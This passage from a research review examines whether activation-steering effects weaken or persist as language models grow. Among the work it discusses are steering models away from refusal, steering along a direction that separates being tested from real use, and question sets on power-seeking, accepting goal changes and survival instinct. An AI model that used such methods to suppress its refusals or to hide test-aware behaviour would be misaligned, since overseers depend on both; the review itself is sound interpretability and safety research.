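The curve adds little to the three measurements. It has three adjustable constants (the floor, the height and the rate of decline), so it can pass exactly through any three points that fall steeply and then level off, and there is no fourth point to test it. A power law with a floor can fit the same points. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, the published curve gives a change of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The floor of 0.081 only reproduces the 70B result, so it is not evidence that steering will keep an effect of about eight points in larger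 models.

Ali and colleagues report the best layer in each model, but this selection can't explain the decline. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements inflates the result, and the inflation grows with the number of measurements. The 70B model has 80 layers and the 7B model has 32, so the selection would favour the largest model.

### Ceilings and "drowning out"

Ali and colleagues use a ceiling effect to explain why steering away from refusal works better than steering towards it. They suppose that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, had already pushed the chat models near the top of the refusal scale, leaving little room for their scores to rise. They say that testing this would take a wider range of behaviours.

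The same idea could explain part of the decline with size. With two possible answers, the probability of refusal depends on the gap z between their logits:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a vector always moves z by 1. The table shows how far the probability moves, in percentage points, for three invented models that differ only in how often they refuse before steering.

| Refusal before steering | z rises by 1 | z falls by 1 |
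|---|---|---|
| 50% | +23 | −23 |
| 80% | +12 | −20 |
| 95% | +3 | −8 |

The internal push is the same in every row, but it changes the probability less as the starting rate rises, and in the lower two rows the downward push has the larger effect. If the larger Llama 2 models were already more likely to choose refusal before steering, this could produce both of Ali and colleagues' main results even if the direction did the same thing in every model. They measured each model's starting rate, but their curve relates the peak effect only to parameter count. Repeating the comparison in logits would largely resolve whether starting rates explain the results.

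They explain the decline by saying that larger models "drown out" the vector with more downstream computation. The layer counts don't fit this explanation well. With the vector added at 0.4 of depth, about 19 layers remain in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B model and 48 in the 70B model. Nearly all the decline occurs between 7B and 13B, a difference of five layers, and the next 24 layers bring a further drop of about one percentage point. More computation could also mean wider layers, but width also grows more between 13B and 70B than between 7B and 13B. The added vector's size relative to the surrounding activations may also have differed between the three models, a problem discussed in the next section.

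The effect of removing the direction may change differently with model size, because Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction mediates refusal in 13 chat models, including large ones.

### Word pairs in Pythia

In the Pythia family, the average effect of steering is larger in the biggest model tested than in the smallest. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, built steering vectors for 23 pairs of contrasting words, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "hot" and "cold". Each vector is the difference in means between prompts that the first word completes correctly and prompts that the second word completes correctly. Billa added the vector to the second set of prompts and measured how much the probability of the first word rose.

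Billa also used the logit lens to measure how accessible each pair was inside the model. This method applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer and checks whether the right word gets the highest score. The last column of the table counts the pairs for which it did on more than 10% of prompts at some layer. Billa calls these pairs steerable, although the count comes from the logit lens and not from steering.

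| Pythia model | Average rise in probability, in points | Accessible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 1.1 | 5 of 23 |
| 410M | 3.8 | 6 of 23 |
| 1B | 2.2 | 7 of 23 |
| 2.8B | 3.0 | 9 of 23 |
| 6.9B | 3.7 | 9 of 23 |

Billa describes the change as a rise of about 3.4 times, which is correct from the smallest model to the largest, but all of it happens between the two smallest models. The effect is slightly larger in the 410M model than in the 6.9B model, and it dips and recovers between them. The number of accessible pairs grows more steadily and levels off at 2.8B.

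The growth may also come more from knowledge than from any change in how directions work. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model that Billa studied more closely, the logit lens found the right word on 47% to 95% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, depending on the subject, and on at most 17% of the rest. A larger Pythia model can answer more of the prompts, which gives a vector more knowledge to act on. That differs from a value direction gaining influence over a choice the model could already make. In Gemma 2 2B, steering had little effect on the word pairs closest to values. It moved the probability by 1.9 points between "positive" and "negative" and by 0.1 between "dangerous" and "safe", compared with 19.8 between "Europe" and "Asia".

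These results don't contradict those from Llama 2, since the Pythia models stop at 6.9B, about where the Llama 2 models begin. The effect of steering may rise up to about 7B and then fall, but we can't tell from these two experiments because they also differ in the behaviour tested, the training data and the amount of chat training.

### Thirty-six models and no clear pattern

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of modifying models' behaviour on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods intervene on the residual stream, so the results are relevant to how well such interventions transfer between models, although none of the three methods uses a value direction.

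Function vectors and task vectors are both meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. Given five pairs such as "hot, cold", a model will usually complete a sixth with the right antonym. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with such examples. The experimenter adds it to the residual stream on a prompt without examples, which is a kind of steering. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer, which the experimenter copies from a prompt with examples into one without, a kind of patching. Da Silva and colleagues tried both methods on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation, and compared the accuracy with each model's accuracy when given five examples.

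With the standard settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. When Da Silva and colleagues searched for the best strength and number of heads in each case, the share rose to 52%. Task vectors did so in 35% of combinations. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, and less reliably in smaller ones. The performance of function vectors showed almost no pattern across models.

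The jump from 20% to 52% matters when comparing model sizes because a model that barely responds at one standard strength may respond well at another. The best strength also differed from model to model, so researchers who apply the same multiplier at every size can mistake a badly chosen setting for a weak representation. However, some models didn't respond at any layer.

The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more truthful. It compares the model's final prediction with the prediction from an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen in between. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, and scored the share of probability that went to true answers. In the first Llama 7B, on which DoLa's inventors had reported their results, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.52. Three later families allow a comparison between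 a small and a large model:

| Family | Smaller model, before and after | Larger model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B, 70B) | 0.43 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
| Qwen 2 (7B, 72B) | 0.58 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.46 |

DoLa had little effect at either size of Llama, and in Qwen, Alibaba's model family, it did more damage to the larger model. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether the models' designs, including the number of layers and the width, explained the differences. They found no pattern apart from one unusual model, Gemma 2 9B, which had been trained to imitate another model. Chat training didn't have a consistent effect either. On average, it made function vectors work better and task vectors work worse.

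### When a vector pushes the wrong way

All the results so far are averages over many inputs. Suppose a steering vector raises the logit gap by 2 on each of 100 questions in a small model. In one large model it raises the gap by 1 on every question. In another it raises the gap by 2 on 75 questions and lowers it by 2 on the other 25. The average effect is 1 in both large models, half of what it was in the small one. A safety team that relied on the vector would need to know whether its effect had weakened on every question or reversed on some of them.

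Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, call the inputs in the last group anti-steerable. They built CAA vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most about attitudes such as wanting power, accepting a change of goals or preferring a small reward now to a large one later. For each set, they added the vector with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit gap between the answer that shows the trait and the one that doesn't. They then fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope steerability. If the slope is 2, raising the multiplier by 1 widens the gap by 2 logits. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

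Steerability varied widely among the inputs in every set. Most questions about accepting a change to a neutral goal had similarly high steerability, while questions about immediate rewards split into two separate groups. In several sets, nearly half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the answers so that the one showing the trait was "A" as often as "B", but the vectors still worked better for one letter than for the other, and the favoured letter differed between sets. In many of the less reliable sets, the letter, or whether the trait called for "Yes" or "No", accounted for a large part of the variation. A trait's vector may therefore partly represent an answer letter. If two sizes of a model have different letter biases, researchers comparing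 them could mistake a change in the response to the format for a change in the trait's causal role.

Tan and colleagues ran the experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. They later added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B and again found high correlations between every pair of models.

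This is good evidence that some behaviours are easier to steer than others over a wide range of model sizes. It isn't evidence that the effect keeps its strength, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the behaviours. If three behaviours had slopes of 2, 1 and 0.2 in a small model and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02 in a large one, the rank correlation would be 1 even though the effect had fallen by 90%. "Mostly" is also fairly generous, because a rank correlation of 0.77 means that the order in one model accounts for about 59% of the variation in the other's. When Tan and colleagues changed the prompts between building a vector and using it, the correlation fell to 0.59, which corresponds to about a third of the variation.

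Changing the prompts affected the two models differently. A changed prompt might, for example, include an instruction telling the model that it wants more power, while the vector came from prompts with no such instruction. How well a vector worked on the original prompts correlated with how well it worked on the changed ones, at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Qwen is larger, but it also has a different design and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to size.

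### Predicting reliability from the activations

If steering reliability depends on the behaviour, some feature of how the model represents that behaviour should predict reliability. Braun looked for such predictors in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 question sets of the same kind. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, meaning they moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. The problem persisted across all seven prompt types Braun used to build the vectors, with between 29% and 43% of inputs anti-steerable for each type.

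The first predictor is directional agreement. A CAA vector is the average of many differences, one for each pair of answers. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between those differences and the vector. Suppose one pair gives the difference (3, 4) and another gives (3, −4). Each has length 5, but their vertical parts cancel, so their average is (3, 0), which has length 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each difference. The ratio of the differences' average length to the length of their average is 5/3 here, and it would be 1 if they all pointed the same way. Braun found ratios of about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable.

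The second predictor is separability, which measures how far apart the activations for the two answers lie along the steering vector, compared with their spread. Both predictors correlated with a larger average effect and with fewer anti-steerable inputs. The correlation with anti-steerable inputs is more informative. When differences cancel, the vector gets shorter, so multiplying it by 1 adds less to the activations, and this alone would shrink the average effect. But there is no obvious reason why a shorter vector would push more inputs the wrong way.

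Both predictors differ from whether the behaviour can be read from the activations. A logistic regression separated the two answers almost completely, even for behaviours that Braun could hardly steer. Billa found the same with word sequences in Gemma 2 2B. A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the probe's best layer moved the probability by only 0.4 points, compared with 35 points at the best layer for steering.

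Braun used only one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to two sizes in each of three families, with 38 question sets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of v)² / (total variance of activations for one answer + total variance for the other)

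where v is the steering vector. To find out why this works, they generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction and buried it among many others. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means pointed along the true direction. If real models behave similarly, steering often fails because the recipe has found the wrong direction. A weak effect in a large model could then mean that the recipe recovers the representation less accurately there, and not that the representation does less.

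For each model, the table gives the rank correlation between the ratio and steerability, and the depth of the layer where steering worked best on average, as a fraction of the model's total depth.

| Family | Correlation, smaller → larger | Best layer, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (4B, 14B) | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.94 → 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B) | 0.79 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.92 |
| Llama (3.2 3B, 3.1 8B) | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.41 |

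The predictor works at both sizes, though somewhat less well in the larger model of each family. The drop is clearly bigger than the uncertainty only in Gemma. By contrast, the correlation between Billa's predictor, the accessibility of a word pair, and the effect of steering rose from 0.42 in Pythia 160M to 0.86 in Pythia 6.9B. So even the relation between representation and steerability has no single trend with model size, which may well be because the two studies used different measures and behaviours.

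The best layers are more of a warning. The two Llama models agree closely with Ali and colleagues' figure of 0.4, but the best layer moves much later in the larger Gemma model and much earlier in the larger Qwen model. A researcher who steered every model at 0.4 of its depth would treat the Llama models fairly and handicap the others, by an amount that changes with size. (Ali and colleagues avoided this by searching all the layers in each model.)

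### What follows about size

Only some of these experiments compare sizes within a family, and fewer still report how the strength of steering changes.

| Study | Several sizes of one family? | Strength reported by size? |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Yes, Llama 2 at three sizes | Yes, lower above 7B |
| Billa | Yes, Pythia at five sizes | Yes, higher at 6.9B than at 160M, but not steadily |
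| Da Silva and colleagues | Yes, in some of 14 families | Yes, with no trend common to the three methods |
| Tan and colleagues | No, four models that also differ in other ways | No, only the order of behaviours |
| Braun | No, one model | No |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Yes, two sizes in each of three families | No, only predictors and best layers |

No single trend holds across methods, families and behaviours. As models grow, the average effect falls for refusal in Llama 2 and rises unevenly for word pairs in Pythia. Task vectors become more dependable in larger models, while function vectors show no pattern. The experiments differ in the behaviour, the amount of chat training and the unit of measurement, so the disagreement can't be traced to one cause. The most stable finding is that behaviours that are easy to steer in one model tend to be easy to steer in others. A small model is therefore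 useful for choosing which behaviours to try, but not for predicting how strongly a large model will respond.

There is even less evidence on reliability. None of these studies reports the share of anti-steerable inputs at several sizes of one family, so it is unclear whether steering is weaker in the larger Llama 2 models because it shifts the response to every request less or because it shifts more responses the wrong way. Ali and colleagues could find out by running the same kind of experiment and recording the change in logits for each request. But the model only chooses between two letters in that experiment, which takes one token, so the results still wouldn't show whether a model recovers from steering later in a longer answer.

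## Comparing the strength of an intervention between models of different size

The strength of a steering intervention depends on the coefficient, the length of the vector it multiplies, and the size of the activations to which the vector is added. Vector length and activation size both vary between models. If researchers use the same coefficient at two model sizes, the model that responds less may have received a weaker intervention.

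### Relative dose

The size of an activation vector h is its norm, or length. Norms usually grow with depth, because every layer adds to the residual stream. They also tend to grow with width. If a typical entry has size s, a vector with d entries has a norm of about s√d, so doubling the width raises the norm by about 41% even if the entries stay the same size.

Differences between model families can be much larger. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured the average activation norm at the middle layer of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It was 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B, 10.4 in Mistral 7B, 267.1 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 403.3 in Gemma 2 9B. A steering vector of length 10 is slightly longer than a typical activation in Llama but only about 2.5% as long as one in Gemma. Width can't explain these differences, since Llama and Mistral are wider than Qwen.

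The usual correction states the dose relative to the activations:

relative dose = |α| × (length of v) / (average norm of h at that layer)

The average activation norm is a reasonable unit for intervention strength because norms vary little within a layer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, in eight models, the standard deviation of the norms was at most 15% of their mean in every layer after the first three.

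Suppose an experimenter steers a small model and a large one with a unit vector. The small model has an average norm of 50 and the large one 200. In both, each percentage point of relative dose raises the refusal rate by 2 points over the range tested.

| Model | Coefficient | Relative dose | Rise in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 20% | 40 points |
| Large | 10 | 5% | 10 points |
| Large | 40 | 20% | 40 points |

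With a coefficient of 10 in both models, steering seems to lose three quarters of its strength as the model grows. The difference disappears when the relative doses are equal. The error can also make the larger model look easier to steer.

Coefficients used in practice differ by even more than this. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) steered with a direction that separates moral questions about a rule from those about consequences. A coefficient of 60 in Qwen 2.5 7B and one of 2 in Llama 3.1 8B were the same relative dose, about 14%, and had the same kind of effect on the models' judgements, though not necessarily an equally large one. Shi attributes part of Qwen's large norm to the compressed format in which the model was loaded, so researchers should measure norms in the exact setup they steer.

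In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the steering coefficients run from 8 to 14 for a Llama model and from 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model. Gemma's larger activations are a likelier explanation for this gap than different conventions for the length of a direction, which the paper gives as the main reason. The paper's steering formula divides by that length, so the vectors added to Gemma are longer in proportion to the coefficients.

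### An audit of 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested how far such choices can distort a comparison between model sizes. They used 17 Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each concept, such as Paris, Einstein or freedom, they took as its direction the difference between the mean activations on sentences about the concept and on neutral sentences.

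The first test used a common recipe, which adds the raw vector with a fixed coefficient at a fixed layer and records the probability of the concept's first token. Across five Qwen 3 models from 0.6B to 14B, the raw vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activation norm, with no clear relation to size, so the same coefficient pushed some models more than twice as hard as others. The effect grew steadily with model size, but because the strength of the push also varied, this does not by itself show that larger models are easier to steer.

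Wu and colleagues then made three changes:

1. They set the dose as a fraction of the activation norm.
2. They chose the layer and strength for each model on some of their 24 concepts and measured the effect on the rest.
3. They scored the log-probability of the concept's words minus that of a matched control's, such as Paris against Tokyo.

Steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer significant. The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The five models' effects, from smallest to largest, were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. The fitted line rises by about 1.4 from the smallest model to the largest, far less than three of the four differences between neighbouring models. The interval comes from resampling concepts, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from having only five models.

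The raw units were only part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used the improved score but kept the raw units and the fixed layer and strength, the trend was not significant. The estimated slope was 0.22, slightly lower than after all the corrections. The original trend appeared only when raw units, a fixed layer and strength, and the first-token score were combined. The audit shows that a careless method can produce a convincing trend, but not that steerability stays constant with size, nor do Wu and colleagues claim that it does.

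Using the same relative depth and strength for every model can also create a false decline with size. When every model was steered at two thirds of its depth, with a push equal to the full activation norm, the share of concepts that passed the tests was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% from the smallest model to the largest. When the layer and strength were chosen separately for each model, the share was between 71% and 100%, and every model did best at about 0.8 of its depth.

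The intervention's effect may really decline above 14 billion parameters. Four of the five models with 24 billion parameters or more had effects between 4.5 and 7.1, while the twelve smaller models ranged from 6.9 to 29.4. However, Wu and colleagues searched fewer layers and intervention strengths in the large models, so they don't infer a trend. Effects were also smaller for abstract concepts than for concrete ones. In Qwen 3 8B, the average effect was 7.5 for abstractions and 20.4 for objects, so a result about a concrete concept such as Paris may not apply to values.

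### Potency and efficacy

Testing each model at the same relative dose still gives only one point on its dose-response curve, which plots the effect against the dose. Pharmacologists describe such a curve by its potency and efficacy. Potency describes how much of a drug is needed to produce an effect, and is often measured by the dose that produces half the maximum effect. Efficacy is the largest effect that any dose can reach.

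A single measurement can't separate them. The table shows three invented models that follow a simple curve, where M is the maximum effect and D is the dose that gives half of it:

effect = M × dose / (dose + D)

| Model | M | D | Effect at 10% dose | At 30% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 points | 10% | 40 | 60 | 72 |
| Large, less potent | 80 points | 30% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Large, less effective | 40 points | 10% | 20 | 30 | 36 |

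At a 10% dose, both large models respond half as much as the small one. A safety team could restore the effect in the less potent model by steering harder, but not in the less effective model, which cannot gain more than 40 points at any dose.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, demonstrates the problem with real models. The study compares two settings for the same model instead of two model sizes, but the same reasoning applies. Researchers usually calibrate steering in ordinary chat, while developers deploy models as agents that use tools to complete tasks in several steps. Researchers often summarize the transfer with a gain ratio, the steering effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. Pinto tested a range of steering doses in both settings, steering models towards refusal or away from it.

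In all five comparisons where Pinto could score the ratio, it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others, so whether steering seemed stronger or weaker in agents depended on the dose. For Qwen 2.5 7B, steered towards refusal, the ratio ranged from 10.05 to 0.84.

The ratios could also be nearly equal when the curves had shifted in opposite directions. At one dose the ratio was 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, and at another it was 1.04 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so steering seemed to transfer almost perfectly in both. But the dose at the midpoint of the curve rose by 21% in Llama, from 4.84 to 5.85, and fell by 37% in Qwen, from 33.0 to 20.6. Both ratios came from doses well above the midpoints, where the curves flatten and a shift along the dose axis barely changes the effect. The rise in Llama's midpoint is the only clear one, and its confidence interval includes zero under a stricter rule about which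 doses to count. The ratio also crosses 1 in the four comparisons that don't involve Llama.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between model sizes that use relative doses. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) steered models along a direction that separates "this is a test" from "this is a real user". Another model scored from 0 to 3 how openly the answers mentioned being tested. Steering raised the average score by at most about 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. But the sweep went up to 2.4 times the average norm in the 7B model and only 1.0 times in the 32B model. In both, the largest increase came at the strong end of the doses, so the effect may not have levelled off. The smaller increase in the 32B model could therefore reflect lower efficacy, lower potency or too low a maximum dose.

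### The usable window

Efficacy in this sense is limited in practice because strong steering damages the output. The usable window is the range of doses that are strong enough to change the behaviour without doing unacceptable damage. This window can close if the model needs a higher dose to respond or breaks down at a lower one.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain mathematically why such a window should exist. They analyse a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, and then test the predictions on eleven language models. The probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the dose rises. Damage, which they measure as the increase in the model's error at predicting text, starts much more slowly:

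damage ≈ k × α² for small α

The damage from steering has no term proportional to the steering strength α because the unsteered model already predicts its training data as well as it can, so a tiny step in any direction barely worsens its predictions. Doubling a small α therefore roughly doubles the benefit but quadruples the damage. At very large α, the damage levels off because the transformer rescales its activations before producing an output. Once the steering vector is much larger than the rest of the activation, the rescaled activation is nearly the same for every prompt, and so are the predictions.

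The tests on real models mostly matched these shapes. In some cases the concept became less frequent again at high doses as punctuation replaced words, and Wu and colleagues also found effects that rose and then fell. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the dose at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the most effective dose below it that keeps damage within a set limit.

A small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 family suggests that the window may shrink with size. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to make models believe that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. Anthropic's model Claude carried it out in these steps:

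1. Put "owl" and then "hawk" at the end of a sentence saying what a caracara is, and subtract the second word's activation from the first's.
2. Add the resulting vector at different strengths while asking each model what type of bird a caracara is.
3. Count the answers that contain "owl", and measure the damage with five simple Python questions.

The smaller models had a range of doses at which they said "owl" and could still write code. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, about Australia's capital and a planet, the range also narrowed with size across the three smallest models.

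The design partly avoids the problem of units because it measures the steering effect and the damage on the same dose scale within each model. Whether a window exists therefore doesn't depend on how the experimenter measures the dose. The rest of the evidence is limited by the small number of questions. With five coding questions, each mistake changes the damage score by 20 points, and three factual questions are too few to show much about steering in general.

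One commenter on the post called the method the simplest version of steering and argued that better methods might keep working as models grow. Another recommended steering more layers, and reported that a different method, which steers through the model's weights, showed no clear limit from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The experimenter suspected that false facts are unusually hard targets, since larger models may recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. That would explain why the larger models were harder to steer towards "owl" without implying that they would be harder to steer towards refusal, where no stored fact contradicts the vector. The experimenter found the difference between sizes more worrying than the overall difficulty.

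The doses at which models broke down in tests by Heidari and colleagues give mixed support. Qwen 3 32B began to return empty answers at 0.8 times the average norm, while Qwen 3 8B did not break down at doses up to 1.0 times the norm. Neither size of Olmo model broke down in the range tested.

### Behaviour-capability frontiers

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measures the window more carefully with a behaviour-capability frontier, which gives the largest change in behaviour that steering can achieve for each permitted loss of ability. Raj built vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The behaviours included refusal, sycophancy (siding with the user's view), acceptance of correction and survival instinct.

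For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering up and steering down had the largest combined effect. For each direction at that layer, Raj then chose the most effective coefficient that stayed within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of lost accuracy on each of three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. To be cautious, Raj applied this budget to the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A coefficient of zero was always an option. Raj then froze the settings and checked them on new questions.

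| Permitted loss | Cases with any steering, out of 56 | Cases that passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest budget, the change in behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from the ability tests. Some of these failures may be noise, because a test with about 1,500 questions can barely detect a loss of 1 point.

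The budget protects only the abilities it measures. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 points, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions, each of which used only 64 problems. The change in behaviour also didn't always carry over to open-ended answers, where steering towards refusal, for example, didn't raise the refusal score.

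Raj deliberately chose models of similar size, so the study can't show whether the frontier shifts as models grow. Plotting this frontier for several sizes of one model family would test the claim behind the owl experiment far better than five coding questions can.

### What equal doses hide

Researchers can equalise the dose in several ways, and each leaves something uncontrolled.

| What is equal | What can still differ |
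|---|---|
| Push relative to the activation norm | How sensitive the model is to that push |
| Push relative to the gap between two classes of prompt | How far apart the model places the classes |
| Loss on ability tests | The size of the push and damage outside the tests |
| Immediate change in behaviour | The push needed, its cost and the rest of the answer |

Relative norm is the easiest to calculate, and it removes the largest differences. The midpoints of Pinto's chat curves differed by a factor of 479 in raw units and by a factor of 21.7 after division by the norm. Without Gemma 3 12B, the normalized factor was 2.7, so the correction worked well for most of the models but badly for that one. The norm also did not explain the shift between the chat and agent settings. Activations were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent setting, which should have made each coefficient's effect stronger, but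 Llama needed a larger coefficient there.

One possible reason is that a few entries can dominate the norm. Suppose an activation has a norm of 400 and one of its entries is 390. The remaining entries have a combined length of about 89. A push of length 80 that avoids the large entry is a 20% dose by the usual formula, which divides by the full norm, but it is 90% of the length of the remaining entries. If such large entries are more extreme at one model size than another, equal relative doses will be unequal in practice.

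An alternative is to set one unit of dose equal to the difference in means, which keeps the intervention close to variation the model produces by itself. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear and hazard judgements, the difference-in-means vectors had lengths of 33 to 59, while the activations had norms of 244 to 391. An intervention as large as the activation norm would have been about seven times the natural gap between frightening and neutral scenes. But if the larger model places the two classes further apart, one unit is a stronger intervention in that model, and the result combines a change in the representation with a change in the model's response to it.

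Matching models by lost ability shows how much control steering gives for a given amount of damage. It can also hide a decline in potency, because a more robust large model will receive a stronger push before it loses the same 3 points. The matching also requires a test whose scores respond to steering. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, stayed flat at every dose when Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token of the prompt, but fell from 80% to 36% when they steered every token. Fluency scores can be just as insensitive. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) compares two steering methods at coefficients with the same fluency score, but in one printed example the text from the first method repeats a sentence over and over while the text from the second continues normally.

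Bhandari and Wade compared compressed and uncompressed copies of a model at the doses where each reached the same change in behaviour, set as a fraction of the uncompressed copy's maximum change, and then measured the loss in mathematics performance. This worked for the sentiment of the text. For the length of the model's reasoning, however, the largest apparent shortening came from doses at which the model stopped immediately and wrote nothing, so the maximum reflected a breakdown rather than shorter reasoning. They fixed this by excluding doses at which more than 10% of answers failed to finish properly. A comparison between model sizes would need the same rule, since models of different sizes may break down at different doses.

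Even without a breakdown, an equal immediate effect may not last beyond the first words. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B towards declining questions they couldn't answer. In both models, a strong enough push made every answer open like a refusal. In Qwen, only about a third of those answers went on to refuse, and the rest returned to answering the question. In Gemma, 87% went on to refuse when the push was larger than the activation's own norm, but only 30% to 40% did when it was smaller. Forcing Qwen to begin with the same words, without steering its activations, also led to a refusal about a third of the time, so the vector may have had little effect in Qwen beyond changing the opening.

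## One axis of evaluative judgement in eight models from 3B to 72B

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) provide the strongest evidence that a value-related direction keeps its causal role as models grow. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, they looked for a single direction behind a model's judgements, whether the question concerned a policy, a headline or the alphabet. They found such a direction in each of eight chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and adding it shifted judgements in all eight. Five of the models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family, which allows comparison across sizes from the same developer.

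### Finding the axis

The main experiments use Qwen 2.5 14B. Lu and colleagues gave it 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one format the model answered A for support or B for opposition, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 9. The statements cover contested issues and don't come from a theory that predicts which values should lie close together.

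To find the axis, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt for 134 of the statements, chosen to balance support and opposition. They then used principal component analysis and took the first component, the direction along which the activations spread out most. Unlike a difference in means, this method doesn't use the model's answers to build the direction, so the first component could have tracked something else, such as topic or sentence length.

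At layer 28 of 48 in this model, the component accounts for 26.3% of the variation in the activations, and a statement's position along it correlates at 0.892 with the model's choice. No other component's correlation with the choice exceeds 0.3.

Lu and colleagues computed the axis separately for the two answer formats and looked for layers where the two versions agreed. They chose layer 28, where the correlation was 0.761. This is a sensible check, because a direction that encoded only the letter "A" should not reappear when the model answers in digits.

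### What adding the axis does

They then steered the model along the axis they had found with the A/B format:

1. Find the widest range of coefficients, from negative to positive, over which average support for the value statements keeps moving in one direction in both formats.
2. Take zero, five evenly spaced strengths below it and five above it.
3. Relabel these strengths so that they run from −1 to 1.
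4. Add the vector at each strength while the model does other tasks.

In one task the model judged each of 175 news headlines as positive or negative. In another it chose between two words with no context. Eighty pairs contrasted a good word with a bad one ("correct" and "incorrect", "kind" and "cruel"), and 20 were neutral ("banana" and "apple").

| Task | Slope in Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|
| Value statements, rated 0–9 | 0.839 |
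| Headlines, two choices | 0.734 |
| Headlines, rated 0–9 | 0.839 |
| Good word or bad word | 0.795 |
| Two neutral words | 0.03, not significant |

The slopes are probably standardised. Responses to statements and headlines run from 0 to 1 and the dose from −1 to 1, so even a model whose responses jumped from 0 to 1 at zero dose would have an unstandardised slope of only about 0.68, and some of the slopes are higher. A standardised slope is close to a correlation, so it measures how closely the responses follow the dose rather than how many percentage points they move.

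The axis also affected judgements about facts. Lu and colleagues gave the model 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA and 30 pairs of words to put in alphabetical order, and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering. They steered it towards the right answer in some trials and the wrong one in others. On the TruthfulQA questions, accuracy shifted in the direction of steering, with a slope of 6.01 in a logistic regression. The unsteered model gets 83% of these questions right. A logistic curve with that slope and baseline would fall to about 1% at full steering towards the wrong answer.

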